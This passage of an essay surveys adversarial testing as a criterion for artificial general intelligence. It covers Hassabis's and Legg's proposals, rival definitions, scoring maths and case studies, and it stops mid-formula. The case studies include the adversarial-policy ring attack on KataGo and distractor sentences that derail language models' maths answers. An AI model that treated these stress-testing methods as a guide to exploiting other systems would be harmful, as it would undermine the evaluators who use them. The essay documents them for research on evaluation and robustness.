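# Adversarially constructed tasks as a test for artificial general intelligence

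## The proposal: pass many tests, then survive a search for flaws

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a system that can do the range of cognitive tasks people can do. Researchers have argued about the term for some 25 years, partly over what a system would have to do before anyone should accept that it is general. Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg, two founders of Google DeepMind, propose that the system first pass a very large collection of tests. Skilled people would then search for something it gets wrong, and the system would count as general only if they found nothing.

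Hassabis, then the company's chief executive, described his version on the Lex Fridman Podcast in 2025 (*Transcript for Demis Hassabis*). He would start with a "brute force test of tens of thousands of cognitive tasks" that humans can do. He would "maybe also" give the system to a few hundred of the world's top experts, people as eminent in their fields as Terence Tao is in mathematics, and allow them a month or two to look for "an obvious flaw". If they found none, he thought one could be "pretty confident" of having a fully general system. He was answering in conversation and offered this as one way of testing among others. He did not say who would choose the tasks, what score would count as a pass or what would make a flaw obvious.

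The proposal responded to a complaint that the systems of 2025 did some things very well and others badly, a pattern called jagged intelligence. At Google's developer conference that May, Hassabis said that anyone could find an obvious hole in a chatbot within minutes, perhaps a high school maths problem or a basic game, whereas a team of experts should need a couple of months to find one in AGI, according to The Singju Post's transcript. That is much more effort, since 300 experts working for one month put in 25 years of labour between them.

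Lex Fridman, the podcast's host, objected that such experts would soon take for granted whatever the system did well and focus on the one thing it did badly. He said people have obvious flaws too, including his own halting speech. Hassabis mostly avoided the objection and turned to what he called lighthouse moments, achievements striking enough to count as evidence by themselves. For example, one could give a system everything written up to 1900 and see whether it arrives at relativity, as Einstein did, or ask it to invent a game as deep and elegant as Go. He has since put more emphasis on the physics version, now called the Einstein test, and has dismissed high scores on fixed question sets as optimisation for narrow tasks, according to 程 (2026), in *被谷歌下架的哈萨比斯，对AGI改口了*. But a single great achievement is weak evidence that a system has no serious flaws, because it might rediscover relativity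 and still lose track of a card game that a child can follow. Hassabis seems to accept this, since he told Fridman he would check for flaws as well.

Legg's version of the test addresses Fridman's point about human flaws. Legg, DeepMind's chief AGI scientist, had set out much the same procedure two years earlier in the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Shane Legg (DeepMind Founder)*. He wanted a comprehensive suite of tests but conceded that no suite could be complete, because people can do too many different things. So once a system passes, he said, people should "take an adversarial approach" and look for examples "where people can clearly, typically do this, but the machine fails". A flaw that people share therefore doesn't count. If they find no such examples, Legg said, then "for all practical purposes" the system is an AGI, even though some undiscovered gap may remain.

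By December 2025 he had firmer rules. In Google DeepMind: The Podcast's *The Arrival of AGI with Shane Legg (co-founder of DeepMind)* (2025), he proposed a suite of perhaps thousands of tasks on which typical human performance is known. Failing any one of them would disqualify the system. A team would then have a month or two to search for flaws, by looking inside the system or by any other means, and finding even one would also disqualify it.

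Legg and Hassabis define AGI differently. Legg's test certifies "minimal AGI", a system that can do what people typically do. He reserves "full AGI" for a system that covers the whole spectrum of human cognition, including developing new theories in physics and composing great symphonies. Hassabis uses "AGI" to mean something close to Legg's "full AGI". At the May conference he defined it by what the human brain can do as an architecture, with Einstein, Mozart and Marie Curie as his examples. The choice of definition greatly affects the search for flaws, because it is much easier to find something that Mozart could do and a machine can't than something that an ordinary adult can do and a machine can't.

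Neither interview sets out a protocol. Google DeepMind has since worked out the task suite in more detail in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), which Legg co-wrote. The paper divides cognition into ten faculties, such as perception, learning, reasoning and social cognition. It proposes testing each faculty with several tasks that vary in format and difficulty, that developers have not seen, and that an independent party audits. A large sample of people does the same tasks under the same conditions, and the system receives a percentile relative to that sample for each faculty. The paper does not include an organised search for flaws, but it leaves room for one. Even for a system at the 99th percentile on all ten faculties, it calls for "further scrutiny" before anyone draws conclusions, because no practical sample of people captures everything people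 can do.

### Definitions of AGI, and the people in them

Whether this is the right test depends on what AGI means, and there is no agreement on that. When OpenAI released its model Astra in September 2026, it said that AGI might have arrived or be imminent. Musser asked researchers about this claim in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google said that AGI arrived years ago, with the first large language models. Joscha Bach, who has worked on AGI since before companies took up the term, said that current machines don't qualify because they need to read so much more than a person does to learn.

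*Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) reviews nine definitions of AGI. One, popularised by Legg and the researcher Ben Goertzel, is a machine that can do the cognitive tasks people can typically do. The paper notes that this leaves open which tasks and which people. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable ...". The roboticist Murray Shanahan's definition requires a system that can learn as broad a range of tasks as a human can. The paper then proposes its own scale. A "Competent AGI" performs at least as well as the median skilled adult on most cognitive tasks, and higher levels require the 90th and 99th percentiles. "Skilled" restricts the comparison to people who have the relevant ability, so a system's English prose is compared only with that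 of fluent, literate adults.

Other definitions borrow from the testing of human intelligence. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) requires a system to match the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It splits this into ten abilities worth 10% each, and only a score of 100% counts as AGI. GPT-5, OpenAI's main model of 2025, got 57%, with full marks for mathematics and zero for storing new long-term memories. François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI tests, defines intelligence by how efficiently a system picks up unfamiliar skills. In *Measuring AGI*, Greg Kamradt, president of the foundation that runs those tests, wants to measure that efficiency relative to humans and leave out tasks that humans can't do. *How to test for artificial general intelligence* proposes the Turing-AGI Test, in which a judge designs several days of work for the system and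 holds it to the standard of a skilled human worker.

A system can count as AGI under one of these definitions and not another. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) examines the claim that generative AI is already AGI because it beats a well-educated adult at many cognitive tasks. It tests the claim against five families of definitions, using evidence from 2024 and 2025. The claim held only under the family based on task performance. It failed under three others, and the result under the economic family was undetermined without data on worker replacement. One author did the scoring, so the exact tally deserves little weight, but the disagreement would be hard to eliminate.

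People who disagree about whether a flaw counts against AGI may be using different definitions. Morris and colleagues require competence at most tasks, and OpenAI's charter requires superiority at most valuable work. A system could meet either definition and still fail completely at several things every adult does, so one such failure is no evidence against AGI in either sense. The same failure would rule out AGI in Legg's sense, because he requires a system to do all the things people typically do. It would also keep a system below 100% on the scale of Hendrycks and colleagues if it fell within one of their ten abilities.

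Nearly all of these definitions use people as the point of comparison. Legg tried to avoid this in his 2008 doctoral thesis, which measured intelligence as performance across an enormous, mathematically defined class of environments, with more weight on the simpler ones. This measure is impossible to compute. It also depends on the abstract computer used to describe the environments, which Legg calls the reference machine. The choice of machine determines how simple each environment is, and nothing in the mathematics favours a particular choice. Legg told the Dwarkesh Podcast that this free parameter led him to human intelligence, in the kind of environment humans live in, as the natural reference point.

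*The Relativity of AGI* (2026) makes two objections to that reference point. The first is that "human" is not a well-defined standard, since people differ in ability, schooling, culture and access to tools. The second is that humans are not general in any formal sense, so matching them would not make a machine general. The second objection is correct but does little to weaken the positions of Hassabis and Legg, who want to know whether a machine has the generality people have and make no claim about all possible problems. The first is more serious, because a tester who says "people can do this" has to specify which people. Burnell and colleagues give one possible answer, a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education.

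### A sample of tasks and a search for one failure

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, so that different systems get comparable scores. A broad capability test, such as the tens of thousands of tasks in Hassabis's proposal, is a large benchmark that covers many abilities and counts how many tasks the system gets right. An adversarial task is a fair task that someone builds or picks because they expect the system to fail it. A riddle whose answer depends on a fact the riddler withholds would not be fair. The tester is the person or program that looks for adversarial tasks.

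The comparison group is the set of people whose performance on the same tasks determines whether a failure counts against the system. It need not include the testers. For example, a linguistics professor may use everything she knows to construct a sentence that the system misunderstands, and the failure counts because any native speaker would have understood the sentence.

An obvious weakness is a repeatable failure, found with little effort, on a kind of task that the comparison group does easily. A single mistake or a failure on one freak question doesn't qualify. Hassabis uses "obvious" more loosely when he talks of an obvious hole that takes a team two months to find. He must mean a hole that anyone would recognise once they saw it. A hole that three hundred experts discover only in the seventh week is not an obvious weakness in the stricter sense, but the system would still fail under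 Legg's rule.

The broad capability test and the search answer different kinds of question. Suppose the designers of a test draw *n* tasks from some pool and score each one 1 or 0. The system's score is

(*x*₁ + *x*₂ + … + *x*ₙ) / *n*

and this estimates how often the system would succeed on tasks from that pool. The estimate gets better as *n* grows. It remains an estimate about the pool, and a kind of task that nobody put in the pool has no effect on it at all.

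The testers look for any kind of task, in the pool or outside it, at which the comparison group nearly always succeeds and the system usually fails. One confirmed example is enough to decide against the system, but no number of successes can prove that no such task exists. Because the testers choose each task based on what they have just seen and, under Legg's rules, on the system's internals, the share of their tasks that the system fails doesn't indicate how often it fails in ordinary use.

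Scoring a fixed test much more harshly narrows the gap but doesn't close it. Legg does this by letting one failed task disqualify the system. *The Geometry of Benchmarks* (2025) does something similar with a formula. It sorts tests into families, such as reasoning, memory and tool use, and an agent's score for a family is its worst result on any battery of tests in that family. Under either rule, a good average can't hide a bad result. But the scoring still covers only tests that someone listed before the testing began, and only the search can add to that list.

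### Two other meanings of "adversarial"

In machine learning, "adversarial" more often refers to altered inputs. Someone takes a photograph that an image classifier labels correctly and changes the pixel values by amounts too small for a person to notice, and the classifier then confidently gives a wrong label. A program usually computes the change from the classifier's internals. An adversarial task in Hassabis and Legg's sense can be stated openly, such as a card game with new rules or a question about which of two cars is bigger. The two senses can overlap. People can still label the altered photograph, and Legg lets his testers look inside the system, so a literal reading of his rule would allow such photographs. They fit poorly with the idea of an obvious weakness, though, because the failure depends on a computed pattern of pixels that no one would come across by setting the system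 ordinary tasks.

The word is also used in security testing, or red-teaming, in which people try to make a system do what its developer has forbidden, such as helping with a biological weapon or a computer break-in. The testers succeed when the system misbehaves, even if it shows great ability in doing so. A system that refuses every such request may still be unable to count the lines meeting at a point in a diagram. In 2023 Legg listed red-teaming among DeepMind's safety work, separately from his test for AGI, which is about capability only.

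The proposal leaves three questions open. Can a system do well on tens of thousands of varied tasks and still have a weakness that testers find quickly, or would the two parts of the proposal nearly always give the same result? Which failures should count against generality, given that people also fail at things and differ greatly from one another? And if a few hundred experts search for two months and find nothing, how much does that show about the system rather than the limits of the search?

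## How a system could pass broad tests and still have an obvious weakness

If every system that passed a broad capability test also survived the search for flaws, there would be no point in paying for the search. The reason to expect that some systems won't survive it is a short argument:

1. A broad capability test samples its tasks from some pool.
2. A system can do well on that pool by means that fail outside it.
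3. People can find tasks outside the pool that the comparison group does easily and the system fails.

So a system can pass the test and still have an obvious weakness. The argument shows only that this is possible. How often it happens depends on how real systems get their scores and how good people are at finding the gaps.

### How well the premises hold up

An engineer can check a noughts-and-crosses program on every position, but nobody can list every cognitive task, so a test of general intelligence can only sample from a pool of tasks. These pools are also narrower than they sound, probably because designers prefer tasks that are short, written and easy to mark. Burnell and colleagues report large gaps in existing benchmarks for attention, learning, social cognition and metacognition (what a system knows about its own thinking). AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026)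 compares published results for GPT-6 Astra, the OpenAI model behind that September's claims of AGI, with the tests of general intelligence that researchers have proposed since Turing. The results covered areas including reasoning, browsing, software engineering, cybersecurity and professional work, but nobody had tested Astra directly on some of the other proposed dimensions.

Not every test draws its tasks from a fixed pool. In the Turing-AGI Test, the judge can design any task and doesn't reveal it in advance, which is why *How to test for artificial general intelligence* prefers it to a predetermined test set. But the test avoids a fixed pool only by having someone search for tasks.

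The premise that a system can succeed by means that fail outside the pool is true in principle, since a system that had memorised every answer in the pool would get full marks and be unable to do anything else. It is less clear whether the premise describes real systems. Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, argued that the neural networks of the time could handle new examples of a familiar task and little more. That is too strong for the systems of 2026. In September OpenAI announced that an internal model had solved the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, and that Astra had formalised and verified the proof. The model could not have looked up the answer, because nobody had found it before. Still, the premise requires only that some of a system's success comes from methods that don't generalise far. A system may reason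 well in mathematics and rely on surface patterns elsewhere.

The only premise that could stop being true is that people can find such tasks. People know from daily life what other people find easy, they can choose each task based on the system's last answer, and no marking scheme limits what they try. Several systems with high scores have failed under this kind of search. The argument justifies running the search on the next system, but it doesn't predict that the system will fail. If testers repeatedly find no such task, the argument gives no reason to discount that.

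### Weaknesses inside the pool

A broad test can miss a weakness in at least four ways. If the weakness affects tasks in the pool the test draws from, a high average score can mask it, or those tasks may be too rare to appear in the sample. If it affects only tasks outside the pool, the system can still score well by using shortcuts that work on the test's tasks or by having trained on similar ones.

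The simplest way a broad test can hide an obvious weakness is by averaging scores. Suppose a test gives equal weight to ten abilities, and a system is perfect on nine and scores zero on the tenth. Its total is 90%, the same as that of a system that scores 90% on every ability. Judged by their totals, the two look equally good, although the first can't do a whole class of things. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks et al.) warns about this case. A system with a total of 90% and zero for storing long-term memories would have a form of amnesia and would have to relearn the context in every conversation.

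Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, proposes a stricter kind of average. If the scores on *n* abilities are *s*₁ to *s*ₙ, the generalised mean is

*M*ₚ = ((*s*₁ᵖ + *s*₂ᵖ + … + *s*ₙᵖ) / *n*)^(1/*p*)

With *p* = 1 the formula gives the ordinary average. As *p* falls, low scores pull the result down more. At *p* = 0 the geometric mean (the *n*th root of the product of the scores) replaces the formula, and as *p* goes to minus infinity the result approaches the lowest single score. Legg's rule that one failed task disqualifies a system works much like taking the lowest score. For the system with nine perfect scores and a zero, the mean is 90% at *p* = 1, 81% at *p* = 0.5 and 0% at *p* = 0. The system with even scores stays at 90% throughout.

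Fourati's own measure takes the average of *M*ₚ as *p* runs from −1 to 1. It lowers GPT-5's score from 58% to 24% and that of GPT-4, its 2023 predecessor, from 27% to 7%. The system with nine perfect scores and a zero would fall below 40%. These figures are a good warning that a profile is uneven, but their exact values don't mean much. A true zero would make the geometric mean zero, so Fourati replaces zeros with a tiny constant. GPT-5's geometric mean of 16% depends on that constant, and would have doubled if the constant were a thousand times larger. Fourati also points out that 24% is close to the 18% that a version of GPT-5 scored on the puzzle test ARC-AGI-2, but this is weak support because percentages on two unrelated tests have no common unit.

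A rare failure region is harder to see, because even a full profile of scores may not reveal it. Imagine a system that fails whenever it has to work out how the writing on a glass door looks from the other side. Suppose that such tasks make up 1 in 100,000 of the pool and that the designers draw 10,000 tasks at random. Each draw misses the region with probability 0.99999, so the chance that all of them miss it is

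0.99999^10,000 ≈ 0.905

or about 90%. To have a 95% chance of including even one such task, the designers would need to draw about 300,000. And including one is not the same as noticing it, since a single wrong answer among 10,000 looks like a slip.

If the system nearly always fails at a particular kind of task, a tester who suspects this can confirm it within an hour by setting a dozen such tasks at five minutes each. Most hunches are wrong, but even if only one in fifty is right, the tester needs about fifty hours on average. Setting random tasks at the same pace would take more than 8,000 hours on average to set even one task of that kind. This advantage depends on the tester guessing much better than chance, so a large random test might be better at finding a weakness that no human would think of.

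### Weaknesses outside the pool

A shortcut is a way of getting the right answer that works only because of how the test's makers built their questions. The questions share some feature that goes along with the right answer but has nothing to do with the ability being tested. Training rewards whatever raises the score, so the system comes to rely on that feature. It keeps scoring well on new questions from the same makers, because those have the feature too, but it fails when a tester writes a question without it. For example, the wording of a question about a picture may reveal what is in the picture, so a system that can't see gets it right. Chollet mentions image classifiers that rely on surface texture.

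In the 1970s, many people thought that playing chess well required the entire range of rational thought, because in humans it involves planning, learning and much else. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world champion in 1997, played well by searching through moves, and it could do nothing else of interest. We can infer a lot about a person from good chess, because no one is born knowing how to play and the person must have used some general ability to learn it. We can't infer the same about a machine that reached the same standard in another way.

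A system can pass a broad test because its developers trained it on very many similar tasks. Chollet gives the example of a table that stores a response for every situation it has been given. In a new situation, it uses the response stored for the most similar one. The table plays better as developers add more situations, and with unlimited data it can master any video game, but it gets no better at handling situations unlike the stored ones. OpenAI Five, a program for the video game Dota 2, trained on the equivalent of 45,000 years of play and beat top human players, yet non-champions found reliable ways to beat it within days of its public release.

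Such a system really can do the tasks in the pool and similar ones, so this kind of weakness is hard to catch with secret test questions, the usual defence against memorised answers. If developers know the format, they can generate millions of similar tasks, and most of the secret questions will resemble tasks the system has already practised. This applies to any test with a public format, including the ARC-AGI puzzles.

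### Skill at a task and efficiency in acquiring skills

Chollet drew a general conclusion from such cases. A score on a task measures skill, and developers can raise that skill as much as they like by building in prior knowledge of the task or adding training data. He therefore defines intelligence by how efficiently a system turns prior knowledge and experience into new skills, taking into account how wide a range of tasks it can learn and how far those tasks lie from what it already knows. Suppose two systems both score 95% on a card game, one after ten practice games and the other after ten million. They are equally skilled at that game, but the first will probably need far less practice to learn a new one.

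Chollet argues that widening the battery doesn't remove the problem if developers know the tasks in advance. They can prepare for a hundred known tasks much as they prepared for one. Intelligence tests for people can use fixed kinds of task because their designers assume that nobody practises for them, but AI developers are free to prepare their systems for such tasks. In the 1960s Thomas Evans wrote a program that solved geometric analogies of the kind found in IQ tests. Chollet says of such programs that the programmer, rather than the machine, has solved the problems. He concludes that the tasks must be new to both the system and its developers.

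Someone who only wants a machine to play chess can ignore the distinction and, as Chollet agrees, should measure how well it plays chess. But the pool never contains every task that people can do, so a claim of generality depends on how the system handles tasks nobody prepared it for.

Sceptics are also no longer the only people who can use the distinction between completing a task and learning to do it efficiently. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports both whether the model completed unfamiliar interactive environments and how many actions it needed. According to the AGI Society, Astra used fewer actions than the median human on 96% of the levels. This is real evidence of efficient learning, but counting actions measures only the experience a system gains during the test, not what it took in during training. The count therefore doesn't address Joscha Bach's complaint,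 reported by Musser, that current systems have to read far too much.

### The two strongest batteries

*A Definition of AGI* takes its ten abilities from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, a model of human cognition that psychologists built from more than a century of statistical work on ability tests. Each ability divides into narrower ones with sample tasks. For long-term memory storage, for instance, a grader might ask about the plot of a film that the system watched last weekend. The 2025 results, with a maximum of 10 points per ability, were:

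| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

In August 2026 the website of Hendrycks and colleagues still listed no later model, so the scores say little about current systems.

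Averaging is less of a problem for this scale than it might seem, because the threshold for AGI is 100%, and a system can't average that without getting full marks on everything. Totals below 100% can mislead, so Hendrycks and colleagues recommend publishing the whole profile with them. They also define AGI by descriptions of tasks rather than a fixed set of questions, so graders can use the best tests available at the time. They suggest rewording questions, or writing similar ones, to catch systems that have trained on the originals. A grader who does this with some imagination is already doing a little adversarial testing.

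That flexibility means different graders may give the same system different scores. The list of abilities is also deliberately incomplete. It leaves out physical skills, the examples are all in English, and the knowledge questions cover only selected subjects. A system could get full marks and still be weak at anything that isn't on the list.

In Google DeepMind's framework, Burnell and colleagues compare a system with people on each of ten faculties separately and don't calculate a total score. Eight of the faculties are basic (perception, generation of outputs, attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition and executive functions such as planning). The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of these. A system that scores below the human median on any faculty counts as having a significant weakness, however well it does on the others.

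This removes averaging across faculties but not within them. Burnell and colleagues say the simplest way to score a faculty is to add up the results of its tasks, though they think a statistical model might do better. Suppose a faculty has ten tasks. Nine are hard, and people average 50% on them while the system gets 95%. The tenth is so easy that every person gets 100%, but the system gets zero. The system's average is 85.5% and the human average is 55%, so the system scores well above most people on the faculty despite an obvious weakness. Reporting each task separately would reveal that weakness.

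The framework's secret tasks in varied formats protect it fairly well against shortcuts, but less well against training on similar tasks, because the list of faculties is public and developers can train systems on any task that fits it. Burnell and colleagues offer the ten faculties as a hypothesis about what general ability requires, and say that researchers still have to show how a weakness in each one affects real work. The profiles they present are of three hypothetical systems, and many of the tests the framework needs don't exist yet.

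Tools also complicate both batteries. Burnell and colleagues prefer to test the whole system, including its built-in tools, and accept that the result then depends on the harness, the software that supplies a model's inputs, memory and tools. If a system searches the web during a test of historical knowledge, the test no longer measures its memory. Hendrycks and colleagues are more suspicious of such help. They argue that developers use web search to make up for unreliable recall, and very long inputs to make up for missing long-term memory, which creates an illusion of generality. For a test of what a system can do, it seems better to count a workaround as long as it works, but testers should then look for where it fails. According to Hendrycks and colleagues, long inputs fail when a task requires days or weeks of accumulated context.

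### Whether a broad enough battery would do

A defender of broad test batteries can accept all four mechanisms and still argue that enough breadth makes them negligible. If a system gets every one of 10,000 randomly drawn tasks right, we can be 95% confident that it fails on less than 0.03% of the pool. Abilities also tend to go together. Fourati notes that people who do well on one broad ability usually do well on others, and Hendrycks and colleagues cite two studies in which many capabilities of AI systems rose with the amount of computing used in training. In Musser's article, Blaise Agüera y Arcas argues that a system that has mastered language can take on an open-ended range of tasks, and that today's language models can call on other modules where they are weak.

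The statistical argument is correct only for the pool of tasks from which the test was drawn, and no one has ever drawn a test at random from all the things people do. Rare failures are also not always minor. If a system handled a billion requests a day, a failure that affected 1 in 100,000 of them would occur 10,000 times a day.

Even very high correlations between scores can't rule out a weakness that all the systems share, because if every system scores zero on an ability, there is no variation to correlate. Between GPT-4 and GPT-5, the total score more than doubled, while long-term memory storage stayed at zero and retrieval and speed did not change. Kriuk (2026), in *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence*, an independently published book, grants that larger models cover an enormous range of tasks but calls the result "broader narrow intelligence", because covering many tasks is different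 from adapting to new ones. That goes too far for a system that learns unfamiliar games in fewer moves than most people, though learning efficiently in one kind of environment doesn't establish that it can do so in others. The AI researcher Toby Walsh, in ACS's *OpenAI says the AGI era is here experts disagree*, says ARC-AGI-3 measures a very specific part of AGI and thinks there will probably never be a single test for the whole.

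The strength of the objection depends on the definition of AGI. If an AGI only has to be able to do most tasks, a good enough battery of tests could establish whether a system qualifies, and a weakness covering 0.03% of tasks would be irrelevant. Under Legg's definition, a system with even one small gap fails, and a random sample of tasks could easily miss that gap.

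## Systems that scored high and failed when someone searched for flaws

The clearest example comes from Go, a board game in which two players place stones on a grid to claim territory and capture each other's stones by surrounding them. Computers overtook the best human players after 2016, when DeepMind's AlphaGo won its famous match. KataGo, the strongest Go program available to the public, came out in 2019, and for three years enthusiasts and professionals played against it and used it to analyse their games. As far as anyone knows, none of them exploited a serious flaw in its play. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, found one by training a second program solely to beat KataGo.

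### The attack on KataGo

KataGo learned Go by playing against itself. Wang and colleagues trained their attacking program by having it play against a frozen copy of KataGo. The attacker learned only from its own moves, because they wanted it to exploit KataGo rather than imitate it. It chose each move by looking ahead at possible continuations, using KataGo's neural network to predict KataGo's replies. It could run that network on any position but had no access to the network's weights. An untrained attacker would have lost nearly every game against KataGo at full strength, so the researchers matched it first with an early version from KataGo's training and moved to a stronger version whenever the attacker was winning often enough.

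The first attacker won by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead under the scoring rules for computer Go. This worked in 99.9% of games when KataGo played without looking ahead. The researchers then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing early. The attacker lost all of its next 1,000 games, so they trained another one.

The new attacker found a weakness in how KataGo judges positions. The attacker gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones around one of the attacker's groups, then encloses the ring and captures it. A human player would notice the danger in time. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and this estimate often drops sharply only one move before the capture. When KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move, which makes it much stronger than the best human players, the attacker won 97%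 of 1,000 games. When KataGo examined ten million, the attacker still won 72% of 50 games.

The attacking program loses to amateur Go players, so its wins against KataGo are evidence of a flaw in KataGo rather than of better play.

People can learn the attack too. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur and one of the paper's authors, studied the attacker's games and then played a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server without computer help. He won more than 90% of the time. He also won after giving the bot nine free stones, a handicap with which a human professional would beat practically anyone. Engadget's *Human convincingly beats AI at Go with help from a bot* gives his score against KataGo as 14 wins in 15 games. Other players have since used the ring attack to beat several other leading Go programs.

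Any Go player recognises this weakness once someone points it out, so it is obvious in Hassabis's looser sense of the word, but it was not easy to find. The attacker needed about 2,200 days of computing on a single V100, an older graphics processor, or 14% of the computing used to train KataGo. Forty V100s would do that in under two months, so a team working under Legg's rules, which allow any method, could have found the weakness in time. A team that only played games against KataGo probably wouldn't have.

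### Repairs that worked only against the old attack

In December 2022, KataGo's developer responded by starting 0.08% of its self-play training games from positions in which the ring attack was already under way, and the original attacker soon almost stopped winning. Wang and colleagues then trained their attacker further against the repaired KataGo. The retrained attacker won 47% of games, using a slightly different ring.

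In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) retested this repair after the developer had continued it for longer, and tested two of their own. In the first, they ran nine rounds in which KataGo trained against the latest attacker, and a new attacker then trained against the improved KataGo. In the second, they built a Go program on a different type of neural network. KataGo's developer had suggested that the usual type evaluates whether stones are safe using a local calculation that fails for large groups, and a different type might not have that problem.

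All three repaired systems did well against the original attacker but lost to newly trained ones. When the defending program examined 65,536 positions per move, new attackers won 56% of games against the official KataGo of May 2024, 42% against the version that had gone through nine rounds, and 78% against the new type of network. Most of these attacks still used a ring, but with a different size or different stones inside it. These differences hardly matter to a human, who can understand the danger once and then defend against every version, but the networks seem to have learned each version more or less separately.

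One attack used a new idea. It led KataGo to give away two stones for no reason, in a position where a rule against repeating earlier positions then stopped KataGo from recapturing. This attack won 91% of games when KataGo examined 512 positions per move, but fewer when KataGo examined more. Commenting on *Beyond the Board*, a post about this research, KataGo's developer pointed out that two of the other attacks were still ring attacks and doubted that the particular variant meant much. If he is right, Tseng and colleagues mostly showed that one weakness had survived every repair, and the variants should not be counted as separate flaws.

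The repairs did make attacks require more resources. One new attacker beat the nine-round version in 81% of games at 512 positions per move, but in only 4% at 4,096. *ResTNet* (2024) combines the two types of network and substantially reduced the success rate of an existing ring attacker, which had averaged about 70%. However, resisting an existing attacker is easier than resisting a new one, and Tseng and colleagues also found that it took few resources.

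Go shows that a system can be far better than any human on average and still have a weakness that an amateur can learn to exploit. This is strong evidence because Go should be a favourable case for robustness: the rules limit what an attacker can do, and the program trains entirely against an opponent trying to beat it. But KataGo is a narrow system that could not have passed even the first part of Hassabis's test. Tseng and colleagues suspect that the weakness comes from self-play training, where a program meets only opponents that share its blind spots. Language models learn largely from human writing, so they may not have the same problem, and we have to examine them separately.

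### School mathematics with changed wording

In some early searches for flaws in language models, researchers slightly changed questions that the models already answered well. For *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues at Apple (2024) took 100 word problems from a popular set of school mathematics questions and generated 50 versions of each with different names and numbers. Most models scored lower on the new versions, which suggests that they had partly memorised the originals. The scores of the strongest models, such as OpenAI's GPT-4o, barely fell.

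The researchers then added a statement to each problem that sounded relevant but had no effect on the answer. In one problem, Oliver picks kiwis on three days, and five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. Some models subtracted the five. Accuracy fell by as much as 65 percentage points for Phi-3-mini, a small model from Microsoft, and by 17.5 points for o1-preview, which was then OpenAI's best reasoning model. This was a better test than changing the numbers, because it exposed flaws in the strong models as well.

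The added text doesn't even have to sound relevant. In *Cats Confuse Reasoning LLM*, Rajeev, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025) used one model to write distracting sentences and tested them on a cheap model, DeepSeek V3. They then tried the successful ones on a stronger model from the same company, DeepSeek R1. Adding "Interesting fact: cats sleep most of their lives" to a mathematics problem more than doubled the chance of a wrong answer. But R1 rarely got the original problems wrong and still answered most of the altered ones correctly, so a tester who tried the cat sentence a few times by hand might well have seen nothing unusual.

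### The dispute over long puzzles

*The Illusion of Thinking*, by Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), also came from Apple and made a larger claim. It tested reasoning models, which write out a long chain of intermediate steps before they answer, on four kinds of puzzle that the researchers could make gradually harder. In the Tower of Hanoi, for example, the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, and may never put a larger disc on a smaller one. With *n* discs, the shortest solution takes

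2ⁿ − 1

moves, which is 7 for three discs and 1,023 for ten. The models did well on short puzzles, and then their accuracy fell to zero. Near that point they also began to write less reasoning, although they had room for more. Giving them the correct procedure barely helped. The researchers concluded that the models' reasoning did not generalise beyond a certain complexity.

Alex Lawsen replied in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) that the tests caused much of the collapse. The models had to list every move, and the Tower of Hanoi with 15 discs takes 32,767 moves, more than they could output. When he asked for a short program that would generate the moves, the models did well. In the river-crossing puzzles, pairs of people must cross in a small boat under certain restrictions. Lawsen noticed that these puzzles have no solution with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three,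 but the scoring still marked models wrong for not solving them.

The objection about unsolvable puzzles is decisive. The objection about output limits explains less, because the models began to fail at around eight to ten discs, where a full list of moves still fits within the limit. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela et al., 2025) repeated both experiments. When only solvable river crossings were included, models solved cases with more than 100 pairs. On the Tower of Hanoi, models still struggled from about eight discs, even when they could work through the puzzle in stages. The models of early 2025 therefore had a real weakness, but it was much narrower than a general collapse of reasoning. A person would also find it hard to write out a thousand moves without a mistake.

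### The car-wash question

In early 2026 a much simpler question spread online: should someone who wants to wash their car walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away? They should drive, since the car has to be there. Wunderlich put the question to 53 models for the software company Opper (*Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*), and 42 recommended walking. He then asked each model ten times. Five got it right every time, 33 never did, and the other 15 varied. GPT-5 was right seven times out of ten. Of 10,000 people who answered the same question, only 71.5% chose to drive, which makes it a weaker example of a task everybody finds easy.

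General ability alone does not explain the result. The five reliable models included leading ones such as Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro, but also Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, a small and older model. The larger Gemini 2.5 Pro was right only four times in ten.

*The Model Says Walk* (2026) looked at how models arrive at the wrong answer. It measured the score

*s* = log *p*(walk) − log *p*(drive)

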